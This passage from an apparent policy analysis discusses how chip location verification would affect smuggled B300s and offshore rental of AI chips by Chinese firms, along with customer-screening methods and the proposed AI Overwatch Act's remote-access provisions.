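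Verification also does little about the chips that smugglers have already delivered, because the buyers have no reason to install new firmware. Those chips will lose much of their value over the next few years as they wear out and newer ones overtake them.

A newly smuggled chip would keep working in China too, unless it had region locking, and its owner could ignore the challenges. The main risk would fall on the companies that bought the chip, declared a location and passed it on. They would have to explain why it stopped reporting, and they could lose access to new chips or face prosecution if they are within reach of American law. This could make smuggling more expensive, but some people will still take the risk because black-market prices for B300s are already several times the American price.

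The method could soon be useful in Southeast Asia, where owners who lost Chinese customers because of the remote access rule are selling B300s. If these machines were already reporting their location, a rack that moved from Johor to Shenzhen would no longer reply quickly to a server in Singapore.

### Rented chips pass every check

Location checks would not flag offshore rental, because the chips, such as the Blackwells that INF Tech rents in Jakarta and those Tencent rents near Osaka, are where their owners declared them to be. Tech Policy Press makes the same point about a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk's rough estimate of what Chinese companies rent is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, so even perfect location checks might have missed more than half of the computing power China gained through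 smuggling and rental combined.

Checks on rented chips have to focus on the customer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use automated tools to search company filings for hidden owners, but this screens a buyer only before the sale. To catch later changes, they suggest that auditors examine how much computing capacity a cloud provider gives each customer. They rate both methods as moderately effective. Comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business is easier, but they rate its effectiveness as low. A company like INF Tech, which openly develops AI, would pass that test without hiding anything.

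The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass in the same defence bill, also covers remote access to chips in overseas data centres, according to Faisal. If the final text keeps that language, the law would address overseas rental as well as smuggling. BIS would need auditors and company records to enforce the remote-access provision, because it can't tell who is using a chip by timing the chip's replies.
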